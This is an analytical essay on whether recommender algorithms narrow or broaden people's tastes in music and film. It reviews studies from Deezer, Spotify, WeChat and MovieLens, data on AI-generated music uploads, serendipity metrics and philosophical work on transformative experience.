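| What she plays | Different songs ÷ plays (Deezer) | Closeness to her centre (Spotify) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 soul songs, once each | 1.00 | Close to 1 |
| One funk song and one Gregorian chant, 50 times each | 0.02 | 0.71 |

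The soul fan is fifty times as diverse as the other listener on the Deezer measure but narrower on the Spotify measure, so both studies may be right. An algorithm that played people new songs in styles they already liked would score well on Deezer's measure and badly on Spotify's. It would also fit Knight's argument about large catalogues.

Villermet and colleagues also compared their listeners with French radio stations. Most stations repeated themselves more than most listeners did, and only two, the publicly funded France Musique and FIP, were more varied than all four groups of users. So even a fairly narrow recommender might widen the listening of someone who used to depend on commercial radio.

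### Simulating the feedback loop

Most field studies follow people for months at best, and few can show what happens when a recommender keeps learning from choices it has influenced. Researchers have used simulations to study this feedback loop. An early and much-cited example is Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's 2018 paper *How algorithmic confounding in recommendation systems increases homogeneity and decreases utility*. "Confounding" here means the system's data mix people's preferences with the effects of its own earlier recommendations.

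In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tried to make such simulations more realistic. Earlier ones often relied on ratings, never retrained the recommender and tested only a few algorithms. Barlacchi and colleagues started with real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 Last.fm users, then simulated the next two years with eight different recommenders. Simulated users followed the recommender with a fixed probability, set between 0 and 100 per cent, and otherwise chose for themselves. The simulation retrained the recommender every month on the results.

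At the end of the two years, music listeners who followed recommendations more frequently had more diverse listening, by the simulation's measure. The effect on shoppers was weaker and depended on the recommender. On Amazon, stronger reliance on recommendations also concentrated sales. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient across products rose from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. The change in concentration was small for music.

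But individual diversity fell over the course of the simulation, however often people followed the recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from looking only at the end of the period, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

That conclusion is too strong, for two reasons. The first is that the probabilities they tested included zero. A recommender that nobody follows can't narrow anyone's choices, so at least some of the decline must come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. Barlacchi and colleagues drew 80 per cent of the items these users considered from things that were already popular or that the user had consumed before. People who choose this way will tend to settle into habits even without a recommender.

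The other reason is how Barlacchi and colleagues measured diversity. They calculated each person's Gini coefficient using only the items that person had consumed. Someone who plays two artists five times each therefore scores 0, the most diverse score possible, and so does someone who plays two hundred artists five times each. If the first listener tries a third artist once, her score rises to 0.24, so exploring makes her look less diverse. The soul fan and the chant enthusiast in the table would both score 0.

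Barlacchi and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that with one recommender, the apparent gain in music listeners' diversity came from spreading plays more evenly over artists they already heard. The simulation also doesn't model acquired tastes, because hearing an artist doesn't make a simulated listener enjoy that artist more. It shows how habits and popularity can reinforce themselves, but we can't use it to estimate how many tastes people lose as a result.

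### Varied plays and changed tastes

A listener's tastes can change completely while the diversity of her listening stays the same. Suppose she divides her listening equally between soul and hip-hop at 20, and equally between folk and opera at 40. Her diversity, measured as entropy, is 0.69 both times, although she has given up everything she used to play.

Researchers could use the map that Anderson and colleagues built to detect this sort of change. They could measure how far the centre of a listener's songs had moved in ten years, rather than how widely the songs spread around it. They would need to leave out the songs that Spotify chose for her, or a change in the recommender would look like a change in the listener. Even her own choices might reflect a new job or a partner's preferences as much as a new taste.

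The diversity of what someone plays can also rise without a change in taste, as when they leave a varied playlist running in a café and ignore it. Google's exploration experiments counted the topics that users engaged with, which can't rule out something similar. Porcaro and colleagues came closer to measuring taste by asking people how open they were to electronic music, but they had to rely on self-reports.

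An acquired taste may even make a person's listening less diverse for a while. If Zadie Smith had come home from Wales and played nothing but Joni Mitchell for a month, her range would have narrowed by every measure of variety in styles.

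## Unfamiliar work outside the feed, and media generated for one person

A recommender that never plays anything strange does little harm if people keep coming across strange things elsewhere. Friends, parents, teachers, radio presenters, critics, concerts, film soundtracks and shops all expose people to music they didn't choose, and people come across films and books in many of the same ways. Knight's argument holds only if such encounters are rare, because hearing style B a few times through a friend can be enough to make the recommender switch to it.

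### How people come across new music

In April 2026, the polling firm Verian asked 2,000 people in France about the main ways they discover new music. Respondents could name several. The table gives some of the results from Crédit Mutuel's *La musique dans la vie des Français* (2026). The bank paid for the survey.

| Way of discovering music | Everyone, % | Aged 16–24, % | Aged 65 and over, % |
|---|---|---|---|
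| Radio | 52 | 25 | 60 |
| Music videos on online platforms | 27 | 34 | 16 |
| Friends, family and colleagues | 26 | 39 | 18 |
| Streaming recommendations | 21 | 50 | 7 |
| Films and series | 18 | 28 | 8 |
| Concerts and festivals | 13 | 19 | 9 |
| TikTok or Instagram trends | 12 | 38 | 1 |

Young people rely on streaming recommendations far more than older people do, but they also hear about music from more sources. In the survey, people aged 16 to 24 named an average of 3.2 sources, compared with 1.9 for people over 65. Some of the extra sources are also feeds, since TikTok and YouTube use recommenders too. Even so, older people who depend on the radio may hear less variety, because most French stations repeat music more than most Deezer users do.

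Americans gave friends a larger role. In 2024, Edison Research's *The Music Discovery Report*, which names no sponsor, found that about half of Americans aged 12 and over thought it important to keep up with music. Of these, 82 per cent kept up through friends and family, 70 per cent through YouTube and 50 per cent through radio. The figure for friends is so much higher than in France partly because Edison counted only people who cared about keeping up and asked about more than their main sources.

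According to Country Aircheck's *Discovery Channels*, word of mouth had risen from 68 per cent in 2016. Over the same period, the share of people who used Spotify more than any other source rose from 4 to 18 per cent, while radio's share fell from 28 to 13 per cent. So recommendation seems to have displaced radio more than it has displaced word of mouth.

*Media Nations 2026* (2026), from the British regulator Ofcom, found that just under nine in ten adults still listened to the radio each week in early 2026. But live radio's share of listening time among people aged 16 to 34 fell from 34 to 24 per cent in four years, according to RedTech (2026), which cites Ofcom's figures. Someone who cuts her listening from ten hours a week to one still counts towards the weekly figure, but has lost most of her chances of hearing something unexpected.

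*All eyes, no ears*, a survey of more than 10,000 people by MIDiA Research, which sells research to the music industry, found that social video was starting to replace some of their music streaming. The clips led to streams and lasting attachments less often than the industry hoped. A few seconds of an unfamiliar song can count as a discovery but give the listener little chance to like it.

None of these surveys asked whether the new music was a kind people disliked or had never tried, so they count a friend who mentions a favourite band's latest album the same as Zadie Smith's husband in the car.

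### Music that other people put on

Interviews give a better idea of how such encounters happen. Jamet, Lumeau and colleagues (2025), in *Recommandations algorithmiques et découverte des contenus francophones*, interviewed streaming subscribers in France and Quebec for a project that the two governments' culture ministries funded. Everyone they spoke to paid some attention to algorithms, but nobody depended on them entirely for new music. Most people found new music while doing something else, and only the keenest listeners set time aside for exploring.

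Clodia, a 36-year-old from Montreal, described hearing a song on the car radio, then hearing it again while shopping, until the repetition got her attention. Style B depends on this kind of repetition, and she encountered it in places where nobody was trying to predict what she would like. A radio station that plays the same songs all week offers little variety but may be quite good at providing this repetition.

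Friends mattered most to people at school and much less once they had settled into adult life. Many adults thought their friends' tastes were too different from their own to be much use. That is a good reason to ignore a friend's advice when looking for more of the same, but not when looking for a change. Smith's husband, for example, was useful to her because he loved something she couldn't stand.

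Headphones can prevent these encounters, whatever the algorithm recommends. Bruno, 37, likes Quebec rap but his partner doesn't, so he listens to it alone on headphones. Valérie, 57, hears American rap when her teenagers take over the speaker at home. In the car, Smith also heard music someone else was playing, and she would have missed it if they had worn separate headphones. Sharing a speaker doesn't guarantee unfamiliar music, though, because some couples settle on neutral music that both can tolerate.

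Social pressure can also make people persist. In the Crédit Mutuel survey, 16 per cent of people, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 to 34, said they had made themselves listen to an artist or style to fit in with a group. Some may have come to love the music and others only to tolerate it. The survey also found that people in rural areas, who have fewer concerts nearby, didn't make up for this by listening more online.

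People seem to enter an unfamiliar genre gradually. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) combined listening records from the streaming service Deezer with a survey of its users. Two of the researchers work at Deezer. The study grouped songs that often appeared on the same playlists and looked for groups that a listener hadn't played in the first six months of their records. People tended to start with songs that were more popular and less typical of the group than the rest, then move towards less popular and more typical ones as they kept exploring. Some had probably heard the popular songs elsewhere first, but Deezer's records can't show this.

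### Friends compared with an algorithm

In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) tested whether friends or algorithms are better at getting people to try new things. They studied 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app. For two weeks in January 2022, a third of the users got articles chosen by an algorithm in the app's "Top Stories" channel. Another third got articles that their contacts had shared, with the contacts' names, and the rest got shared articles without the names. An article counted as new to a user if she hadn't clicked on its topic, one of 60, in the previous month.

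Contacts exposed people to about 1.3 per cent more new topics than the algorithm did. But among the articles people clicked on, new topics were 2.8 per cent more common with the algorithm than with unnamed contacts. Showing the contacts' names closed only part of this gap.

An exaggerated example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. A user's friends share 100 articles, 52 of them on new topics. She clicks on 5 of those and 10 of the others. An algorithm then shows her 100 articles, 50 of them on new topics, and she clicks on 8 of those and 12 of the others. The algorithm shows her fewer articles on new topics, but they make up 40 per cent of her clicks, up from 33 per cent, because it is better at finding the unfamiliar articles that she is likely to open.

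The experiment was large and randomised, though two of its three authors had ties to Tencent, which owns WeChat. It may understate the differences, because users whose contacts had shared too little got algorithmic articles to fill the gap. But it defined novelty loosely. People had clicked on an average of 12.5 articles in the previous month, so most of the 60 topics would have been new to a typical user. A devout person who had not opened an article about religion that month would count as discovering the subject.

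The result applies only partly to art. It suggests that algorithms can be better than casual sharing at revealing discovered tastes, but neither kind of feed made anyone persist long enough to acquire a taste. The contacts had only tapped a button to share an article with everyone they knew, without choosing it for a particular friend, explaining why it was good or getting the friend to stick with it.

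### Whether people follow recommendations at all

The film scholar Frey, in *Netflix Recommends*, thinks that both admirers and critics of recommenders exaggerate their importance. He disputes their shared assumptions that these systems are new, work well and are used by most people. He traces recommenders back to older ways of helping people choose, and his research, which included a survey of more than 2,000 users, found that viewers trust and use them less than either side supposes. People use many sources to choose films and series, and he thinks they want guidance from critics and curators more than ever.

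If Frey is right, a narrow recommender leaves more room for other influences than Knight's model allows. But Frey's survey is better evidence of what people trust than of what influences them, because people can't always tell when they are following a recommendation. A viewer who ignores the "98% match" label and scrolls until something appeals to her is still choosing from titles that Netflix has put near the top. When Netflix changed its recommender in the experiment on 8.5 million users, the distribution of plays changed too, whatever those users thought of its recommendations.

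### When viewers could avoid the news

People can also lose unplanned encounters without any recommender. The political scientist Markus Prior described one case in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007). When most American homes had only a few television channels, the networks showed the news at about the same time in the early evening. Many people who would have preferred entertainment watched it anyway and learned something about politics. Once cable television, and later the internet, gave them alternatives, they saw less news, while people who liked news could watch as much as they wanted. Prior found that the two groups drew further apart in how much they knew about politics and how often they voted.

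Averages can hide such a change. If two people each watch half an hour of news, one of them by accident, and after getting cable that person stops while the other watches an hour, the average is still half an hour.

Demanding art may have lost some of its audience in the same way. Someone who once sat through a televised opera because the other channels were worse can now watch something she already likes, and switching off her recommendations wouldn't get her watching opera again.

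News also differs from art in that a viewer can learn who the president is from a bulletin that bores her, but she can't acquire a taste for opera without at some point enjoying it. The networks' bulletins covered much the same events, so it hardly mattered which one people saw by accident. But when choice was scarce in music, people heard only what a few programmers had picked, and more choice gave them access to styles those programmers never played.

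Listening records don't fit Prior's pattern well either. In the study of new Spotify users, people with the narrowest listening generally increased their discovery of new artists the most. They should have gained least if wider choice mainly helped people who were already curious. Some of the new artists may have sounded much like their old favourites, but the number of genres that new users heard also rose.

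### Making the song instead of finding it

The works discussed so far were all made for more than one person. Monash Lens' *Entertainment v culture* imagines a viewer who picks a genre, a director, a few plot devices and some stars, and five minutes later watches a film that a streaming service has generated for her. She enjoys the films but begins to find them formulaic, and feels oddly unfulfilled although she always gets what she wants. The essay argues that personalisation is limited mainly by the cost of making what each person wants, and that generation could remove most of that cost. It also warns that people who never meet things they dislike lose the ability to judge and criticise.

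Even a huge catalogue can't fit anyone exactly. Suppose a song has twenty features, such as tempo, mood and type of voice, each with three possible settings. That makes about 3.5 billion combinations. Jamet and colleagues put a streaming catalogue at more than 50 million tracks. Even if 50 million tracks were all different, they would cover only about one combination in seventy. A listener who wants a slow, sad soul song with a woman's voice will therefore usually also get something she didn't ask for, such as an odd guitar part, which may be how she starts to like folk music.

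A generator could match all twenty features and leave the guitar out. It could also match nineteen and change one on purpose, which is hard to do with a catalogue. Such small changes might make unfamiliar music easier to approach. The table uses the same invented listener as before, whose picture of music starts at soul (0) and moves halfway towards each song she hears. Joni Mitchell is at 4. The listener still enjoys a song less the further it is from her picture, but the service can now generate songs between soul and Joni Mitchell.

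| Hearing | Mitchell from the start, enjoyment | Her picture afterwards | Song with generated steps | Enjoyment | Her picture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 2 | Generated, at 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | Generated, at 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.5 | Mitchell, at 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.75 | 3.75 | Mitchell, at 4 | 9 | 3.5 |

The steps take her to Mitchell slightly more slowly, but she never has to sit through a song she hates. The listeners Moscati and colleagues studied may have done something similar when they started with a genre's popular, less typical songs. But the example assumes that taste changes smoothly with exposure, and Smith's taste for Mitchell didn't develop that way.

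The service would also need a reason to introduce the listener to other kinds of music. With a fixed catalogue, her boredom can force even a short-sighted recommender to try something else. A generator could keep making new soul songs that differ just enough to put off that boredom. If it succeeded, she would have less reason to move on from soul than she has now.

Music generated for one listener would also weaken the other ways people acquire new tastes. Unless the listener shares a song, radio stations can't play it or critics explain it. Friends who have their own generated songs would have less reason to play music for each other.

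### How much generated music people hear

Services such as Suno and Udio already let people generate a complete song from a written description. The best figures on how much of this music reaches streaming services come from Deezer, which has run a detection tool since the start of 2025. In August 2025, Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 fully generated tracks a day, about a fifth of its daily uploads (Michigan Public, 2025). The number had risen to nearly 75,000 by April 2026 (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*) and to nearly 90,000 by July (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

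It was still nearly 90,000 in October, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement from the company, says these tracks get only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning somebody had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine listening could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

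Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks it detects as AI-generated, so these figures don't show how often people would play them if it did. The tool can also miss songs from some generators. Most of what it counts is not personal media. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said in 2025 that much of the material was essentially spam, though his team had wondered whether it reflected a new musical scene or a change among younger listeners. Deezer's figures also leave out songs that people generate for themselves on Suno and play there.

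Sound quality may not be what keeps listeners away from generated music. Deezer (2025) paid the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries, and 97 per cent couldn't distinguish two generated songs from a real one. If they had to label all three songs correctly, about 12.5 per cent would have succeeded by tossing a coin for each song, compared with the 3 per cent who did, so the generated songs seem to have misled them.

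Attitudes are more divided. Two-thirds of streaming users in the Deezer survey said they would try fully generated music once, while 40 per cent said they would skip it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in generated music fell between May and November as some people turned against it. Deezer plans to let users exclude generated music from search results by the end of 2026.

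People don't always know when they are hearing generated music. In 2025, songs by a generated band appeared in Spotify users' Discover Weekly playlists. In June 2026, Deezer reported that 43 per cent of people switching to it from other services had generated tracks in their playlists.

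## Whether surprise can be designed

If people come across less unfamiliar work by accident than they used to, the services that fill their time could try to supply some on purpose. A service can plan a surprise for a listener, just as friends can plan a surprise party for a guest of honour, because surprise depends on the expectations of the person being surprised.

Cheung and colleagues measured the surprise of chords as −log₂(p), where p is the chord's probability. The same measure can show how much more a song surprises a listener than the service that chose it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the next song on her playlist will be by Joni Mitchell. If it is, her surprise is 6.6 bits. The service's surprise is zero, because it put the song there and was certain it would come.

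The recommender's forecast can also fail without her being surprised, as when a friend tells her about a Bulgarian choir and she searches for it. Exploration bonuses lead a system towards things it can't predict, though she may be able to predict them. A recommender that could forecast every response would have nothing to learn by exploring, but it could still surprise its users.

People might learn to expect the surprises. If a service put an odd song in every tenth slot, listeners would soon know when one was coming, though not which song it would be. If the song were equally likely to come from any of 100 styles, its style alone would carry 6.6 bits of information.

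Some people also want to feel that nobody arranged the surprise. *Building Serendipity into Recommender Algorithms on Online Platforms* (Krook, 2025) contrasts the serendipitous life with the curated one. Its main example is the University of Sydney's Fisher Library, which in 2011 began clearing its shelves of books that nobody had borrowed for five years. More than 500,000 books, nearly half the collection, went to a remote store. Students could still order them from the catalogue but could no longer find them by chance on the shelves.

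But librarians had sorted the old shelves, often by theme, so a student looking for one history book would pass others nearby. They had planned a room where such finds were likely, without planning which book she would find. A service could also plan the conditions for surprise without choosing the particular item.

### Scoring serendipity

To build serendipity into a recommender, engineers need some way to score it. Kotkov and colleagues, whose definition Oku (2026), in *RecField*, uses, treat it as a combination of relevance, novelty and unexpectedness. A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them:

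Serendipity = relevance × novelty × unexpectedness

In the invented example below, a viewer has watched three science-fiction films. Relevance is the estimated chance that she will like a film, and novelty is the chance that she hasn't heard of it. Unexpectedness is the film's average distance from those three, where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common.

| | Space sequel | Japanese family drama |
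|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Distance from each film she has watched | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Unexpectedness | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Serendipity | 0.036 | 0.288 |

A recommender that ranked by relevance would pick the sequel, but the drama's score here is eight times as high. Multiplying the three numbers also keeps out films that are merely strange. If the system added them instead, a drama she was certain to hate would score 1.7 and beat the sequel's 1.3.

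The same feature rules out a film that she would dislike now and love later. Suppose the drama has a 2 per cent chance of pleasing her this evening. Its score falls to 0.014, less than half the sequel's. If the system instead used her chance of enjoying it in ten years, say 90 per cent, the score would be 0.648. The formula does not specify when to measure her opinion.

Once the viewer has seen the drama, its novelty is zero, so the formula also gives it a score of zero, even if she has begun to like it. A system that followed the formula strictly would show her each strange film only once, which would do little to help her acquire a taste for such films.

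Researchers can also ask people directly. Oku adapted a questionnaire by Kotkov and colleagues that separates several meanings of "unexpected". A viewer may not have expected a recommended film to interest her, may think she would never have found it herself, may find it unlike what she usually watches, or may be surprised that the system chose it. Another item asks whether discovering the film broadened her preferences. This item comes closest to measuring a change of taste, but people who answer a few minutes after finding a film are partly guessing.

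### Trials with listeners and viewers

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, tested whether a push towards an unfamiliar genre has any lasting effect. More than 300 Spotify users took part in four sessions over six weeks. Each chose one of 13 genres to explore, from a list that put the genres furthest from their current taste at the top. They then got a playlist from that genre, and from the second session they could adjust it with a slider. The slider set the weight w in this formula:

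Song's score = w × fit with the listener + (1 − w) × fit with the genre

People started with w, the weight given to their own taste over fit with the genre, randomly set to either 0.8 or 0.2. For a soul fan exploring folk, a folk song that sounds a lot like soul might rate 0.9 for fit with her taste and 0.2 for fit with the genre. Its overall score would be 0.76 when w is 0.8 and 0.34 when w is 0.2. A traditional ballad with the two ratings reversed would score 0.34 and 0.76. The starting value therefore determined whether people began with the genre's most familiar songs or its most typical ones.

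It influenced where people set the slider in the second session, but the effect faded as their choices diverged. Over time they found the playlists closer to their tastes and more helpful for exploring the genre, and perceived helpfulness rose more for those who explored further from their usual music. After six weeks, the songs they played most on Spotify had also moved somewhat closer to the genre they had chosen.

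This study is one of the few to have looked for a change in people's ordinary listening, but everyone in it used the tool, so it had no comparison group. Someone who picks folk from a list may already be getting curious about folk. The tool also saved its playlists to people's Spotify accounts, so playing them may have shifted the figures without any change of taste.

In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) report a six-week field experiment with 1,859 active MovieLens users in late 2022, with three months of follow-up. They sorted the site's films into 24 clusters. One group of users got a new row at the top of the home page with films from all 24 clusters, a second got a row with a slider for choosing among five levels of diversity, and a third, the comparison group, got no new interface. The broader selections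 still came from films the system had already picked as suitable for each user.

The results depended on how varied a person's past viewing had been. Among people with narrower tastes, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month during the experiment, compared with 5.7 times in the control group. In the three months after the slider disappeared, they still opened more film pages per visit (2.4 against 1.7). People with broader tastes seem to have gained less, perhaps because they already had plenty of variety. During the experiment, those with the slider added 0.69 films per visit to their wish lists, compared with 1.03 in the control group.

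The new designs got some people to look around more, but Sun and colleagues reported no clear change in the variety of films that people went on to rate, so there is little sign that they watched different kinds of film. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Sun and colleagues reported eight differences with p below 0.05, out of 84 possible comparisons (seven measures, two kinds of user, two periods and three pairs of designs). About four would fall below that threshold even if the designs had no effect.

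RecField takes a less direct approach. On this website, people arrange films in groups on a large canvas. When someone puts several films together, the site suggests others that share something with all of them, such as a director or a composer. Oku asked 57 people in Japan to spend about ten minutes making a profile of films that interested them, with the suggestions switched on for 29 of them and off for 28.

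The suggestions made no significant difference to how serendipitous people found the site. People with suggestions agreed more that they sometimes came across unexpected films there (3.59 out of 5, against 3.07 without), but in a group this small the gap could be chance. But they also agreed more that their favourite films had broadened their preferences (3.16 against 2.61) and that the site had made them want to watch those films (4.02 against 3.61). They didn't find their favourites significantly newer or more unexpected.

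Only 15 of the 108 favourites that this group assessed came directly from the suggestions. When Oku left those out, the gap in broadened preferences was just as large. Oku argues that the suggestions led people to search for related films and reconsider ones they knew. If so, a company that counted only clicks on its recommendations would miss most of their effect.

The evidence for this is modest. An average of 3.16 is barely above "neither agree nor disagree". Each person assessed up to five films, and Oku treated those answers as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. People who received suggestions had also seen fewer of their favourites before, and a film someone has already watched is less likely to broaden their tastes.

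A listener's response also depends on what she is listening for. Someone who wants music to work to may reject a piece that she would enjoy thinking about in the evening. *Unknown pleasures* (2024) examined how people responded when an algorithm recommended unfamiliar Australian art music. It identified functional, emotional and intellectual ways of engaging with music. Together with familiarity and the sound of the music, these helped predict how people rated the recommendations. The listeners were surprisingly able to engage with music they didn't know. This counts against the assumption that unfamiliar work has to start with a low score, although a first rating isn't evidence of a lasting taste.

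Services could also prepare people for what they are about to hear. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) tested introductions to songs outside people's usual preferences. The best predictor of interest was how absorbed listeners became in the introduction's story. Learning something about the artist or the music's social background had a weaker effect but was easier to bring about. Nguyen's friend gave a similar kind of introduction when he praised the rhythm of *Culture*.

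### How much unfamiliar work people will take

More surprise isn't always better. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (Ayiku, Emebo and Osei, 2026) defines exploration saturation as the point beyond which more exploration no longer benefits the user. If a user's benefit at four rising levels of exploration is 0.30, 0.36, 0.37 and 0.35, she reaches saturation at the fourth.

Ayiku and colleagues looked for saturation points in existing records from 6,040 MovieLens users and 1,000 Last.fm users. They ran four kinds of recommender on the records and checked how often a person's real next choice appeared in the recommended list. As the lists became more varied, this hit rate tended to level off, fluctuate or fall. Users with short histories reached saturation earlier, so Ayiku and colleagues argue that systems should adjust the amount of exploration to each person.

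These results don't show that newcomers dislike surprises. The people in the records never saw these lists, so a film that someone would have loved counts as a miss unless they happened to choose it next. The result may also be an artifact of the method. When comparing individuals, Ayiku and colleagues placed each person's saturation at the first step where the hit rate did not rise. Someone with a short record may have no hits at either of the two lowest levels, which the method would count as saturation at the first step.

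Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. His system groups films by their descriptions and lets users decide how much to explore. With exploration on, about two-thirds of the recommended list comes from groups the user has rarely visited. To test whether people would like this, he had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulate 300 users from their MovieLens histories and choose between a list with exploration and one without.

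| Films in the user's history | Films in each list | Exploratory list preferred, % |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 48.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 72.7 |
| 50 | 10 | 60.8 |

No people took part, and Bianchi accepts that the model's choices can't substitute for human ones. Both lists also did poorly on the usual measure, the share of users who got at least one film they had rated highly. That share was at most 3 per cent, compared with 65 to 80 per cent for ordinary collaborative filtering, so the model was mostly choosing between two lists of near-random films.

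So neither study is good evidence that a service should shield newcomers from unfamiliar work. In the listening data that Datta and colleagues analysed, people explored most in their first weeks on Spotify, which is evidence against shielding them. But they explored by choice, and might have been less patient if the service had picked unfamiliar music for them.

### Four designs and their costs

A service could add surprise by making random choices, letting users set controls, using human curators, or adopting aims like those of a public broadcaster. These methods differ in what they require and who pays for them.

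| Design | What it needs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Very little engineering | Listeners, who sit through more songs they dislike, and the company, if some of them leave |
| User-controlled exploration | A control that people notice and use | Mainly users, in time and effort |
| Human curators | Skilled staff with freedom to take risks | Subscribers or advertisers |
| Public-service aims | Editors, a well-labelled catalogue and agreement on what to promote | Taxpayers or licence-fee payers, or a company willing to accept less engagement |

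Krook wants platforms to show random and less popular items from time to time, introduce new genres and ask users whether they would like a more diverse feed. His argument draws on the library and on nostalgia for the early internet, and he doesn't test the proposal. He also warns that promoting obscure items isn't enough, because a service can show people only niche work and still trap them in a few genres.

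Noise helps the listener in Knight's model partly because there are so few styles that the same one soon comes up again. Suppose a service has 100 styles and picks one song in ten at random. Each style then comes up by chance about once in 1,000 songs. A listener who plays 20 songs a day would wait about eight months to hear style B five times. If the service instead picked one unfamiliar style at random and used it for all the random slots that month, she would hear B five times in three days. The second version is no harder to build, but if she dislikes the style, she will keep hearing it all month.

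User control imposes nothing on anyone. It also suits people like Zadie Smith in the record shop, who wished she liked more than she did. But in Sun and colleagues' experiment, users moved the slider less than once each on average. When surveyed, people tended to be more satisfied with the ready-made row than with the slider. In earlier interviews, 12 of 16 users said they had felt stuck with recommendations that were too narrow, but most of those who expressed a view on this were neutral. A control costs the company little, partly because so few people use it.

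Human curators can stick with a difficult style, explain it and bring it back later. An editor who costs £60,000 a year and chooses music for a million listeners costs 6p per listener. Giving each of those listeners one hour of personal attention a year would take about 600 full-time editors, or £36 per listener. Curators are affordable when they choose for everybody, but then they can't know who has already heard style B four times. Hiring people also doesn't guarantee adventurous choices, since Deezer's editors favoured popular artists more than its algorithm did.

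Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, want editors to work alongside the algorithm. They borrow principles from public broadcasters such as the BBC, which try to give a whole population some shared experience of diverse culture. Editors who answer to a knowledgeable community would choose categories to promote, such as films by women or music from West Africa. The system would then measure each user's familiarity with a category, meaning the share of its works that she is likely to come across before she stops looking down her list. Commonality is the product of these figures over all users:

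Commonality = familiarity of user 1 × familiarity of user 2 × … × familiarity of the last user

Suppose a service has two users. If each comes across half the works in a category, commonality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one comes across 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, the average is the same but commonality is only 0.09. A service can't make up for neglecting one user by showing more of these works to an enthusiast. Most measures of diversity average over users and would rate the two cases equally.

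Ferraro and colleagues tried this on data about films, music and books. When they mixed the promoted works into personalised lists, commonality rose but the lists matched people's recorded tastes less well. They treated the poorer match as a drawback, and in the short term it probably is one. But their records couldn't show whether anyone would have come to like the promoted works, so the drawback could be smaller over several years.

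Commonality counts a person as familiar with a work once they have come across it, and doesn't measure surprise, liking or repeat hearings. Recommending for commonality can still help people acquire tastes, because those who have heard the same strange record can argue about it and persuade each other to try it again. A subscription company gets little from those conversations and could lose customers to a rival that matches their tastes more closely. A public broadcaster has less to lose from such competition, which may help explain the unusual variety on FIP and France Musique.

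## Who should judge a change of taste

An optimiser that plans over a listener's lifetime has to score lives in which their taste changes, and the scores depend on whether it uses the earlier or the later taste. In the invented example below, a soul fan might come to love opera. Her earlier and later selves each score a year of soul and a year of opera out of 100.

| Who is judging | A year of soul | A year of opera |
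|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self, a soul fan | 70 | 40 |
| Her later self, an opera fan | 50 | 90 |

Each self prefers her own music, and the four numbers don't determine which row an optimiser should use. *Constructive Alignment* makes the same point about AI systems in general. Once designers accept that a system's users will change, they can't say what the system should aim for until somebody decides which changes count as improvements.

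### Choosing without knowing

The philosopher Laurie Paul, whose idea of transformative experience Alfano applied to YouTube, thinks people face a similar problem when they choose for themselves. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* starts from the usual account of rational choice, in which a person values each possible outcome, multiplies the value by its probability and adds up the results. As Villiger (2024) explains in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, a person who values an outcome by what it would be like for her has to imagine living it, and Paul thinks people can't do this for a kind of experience they have never had. The experience may also change what the person cares about, so she doesn't know which preferences she will have afterwards. The soul fan could fill in the 70 in the table, but the 40 would be a guess and she would have to leave the bottom row blank.

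One reply is that she could ask other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience describes a mystery box invented by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems perfectly rational to look. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, also points out that a person can know she will like something without knowing what it is like. A recommender's records of similar listeners could provide evidence of what she will like.

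Paul replies that a choice made this way isn't authentic, because the person learns the value of her future from other people instead of grasping it herself. Bykvist objects that if someone wants a child because she thinks it will make her happy, and then finds good evidence that it won't, she can use that evidence without giving anyone else control of her life.

It is harder to know whether the other people are similar enough. Sarah Moss gives an example about childbirth, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If half of mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who might decline one can't assume that her own chance of finding it miraculous is a half. A recommender's records have the same weakness, because a soul fan who never sought out opera may differ from the soul fans who did.

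The listener may also have preferences about her own preferences. *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste* (Arielli, 2016) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that people may prefer bridge to poetry but think it better to prefer poetry. If the soul fan wishes she liked opera, an optimiser has some reason to use the bottom row before she comes to like it. But Arielli points out that somebody can call classical music superior, prefer pop singers and have no intention of changing. He also imagines a horror fan who wishes he loved romantic comedies because his partner does, a wish that would last only as long as the partner's taste. A system would need to know how strong such a wish was and the reason for it.

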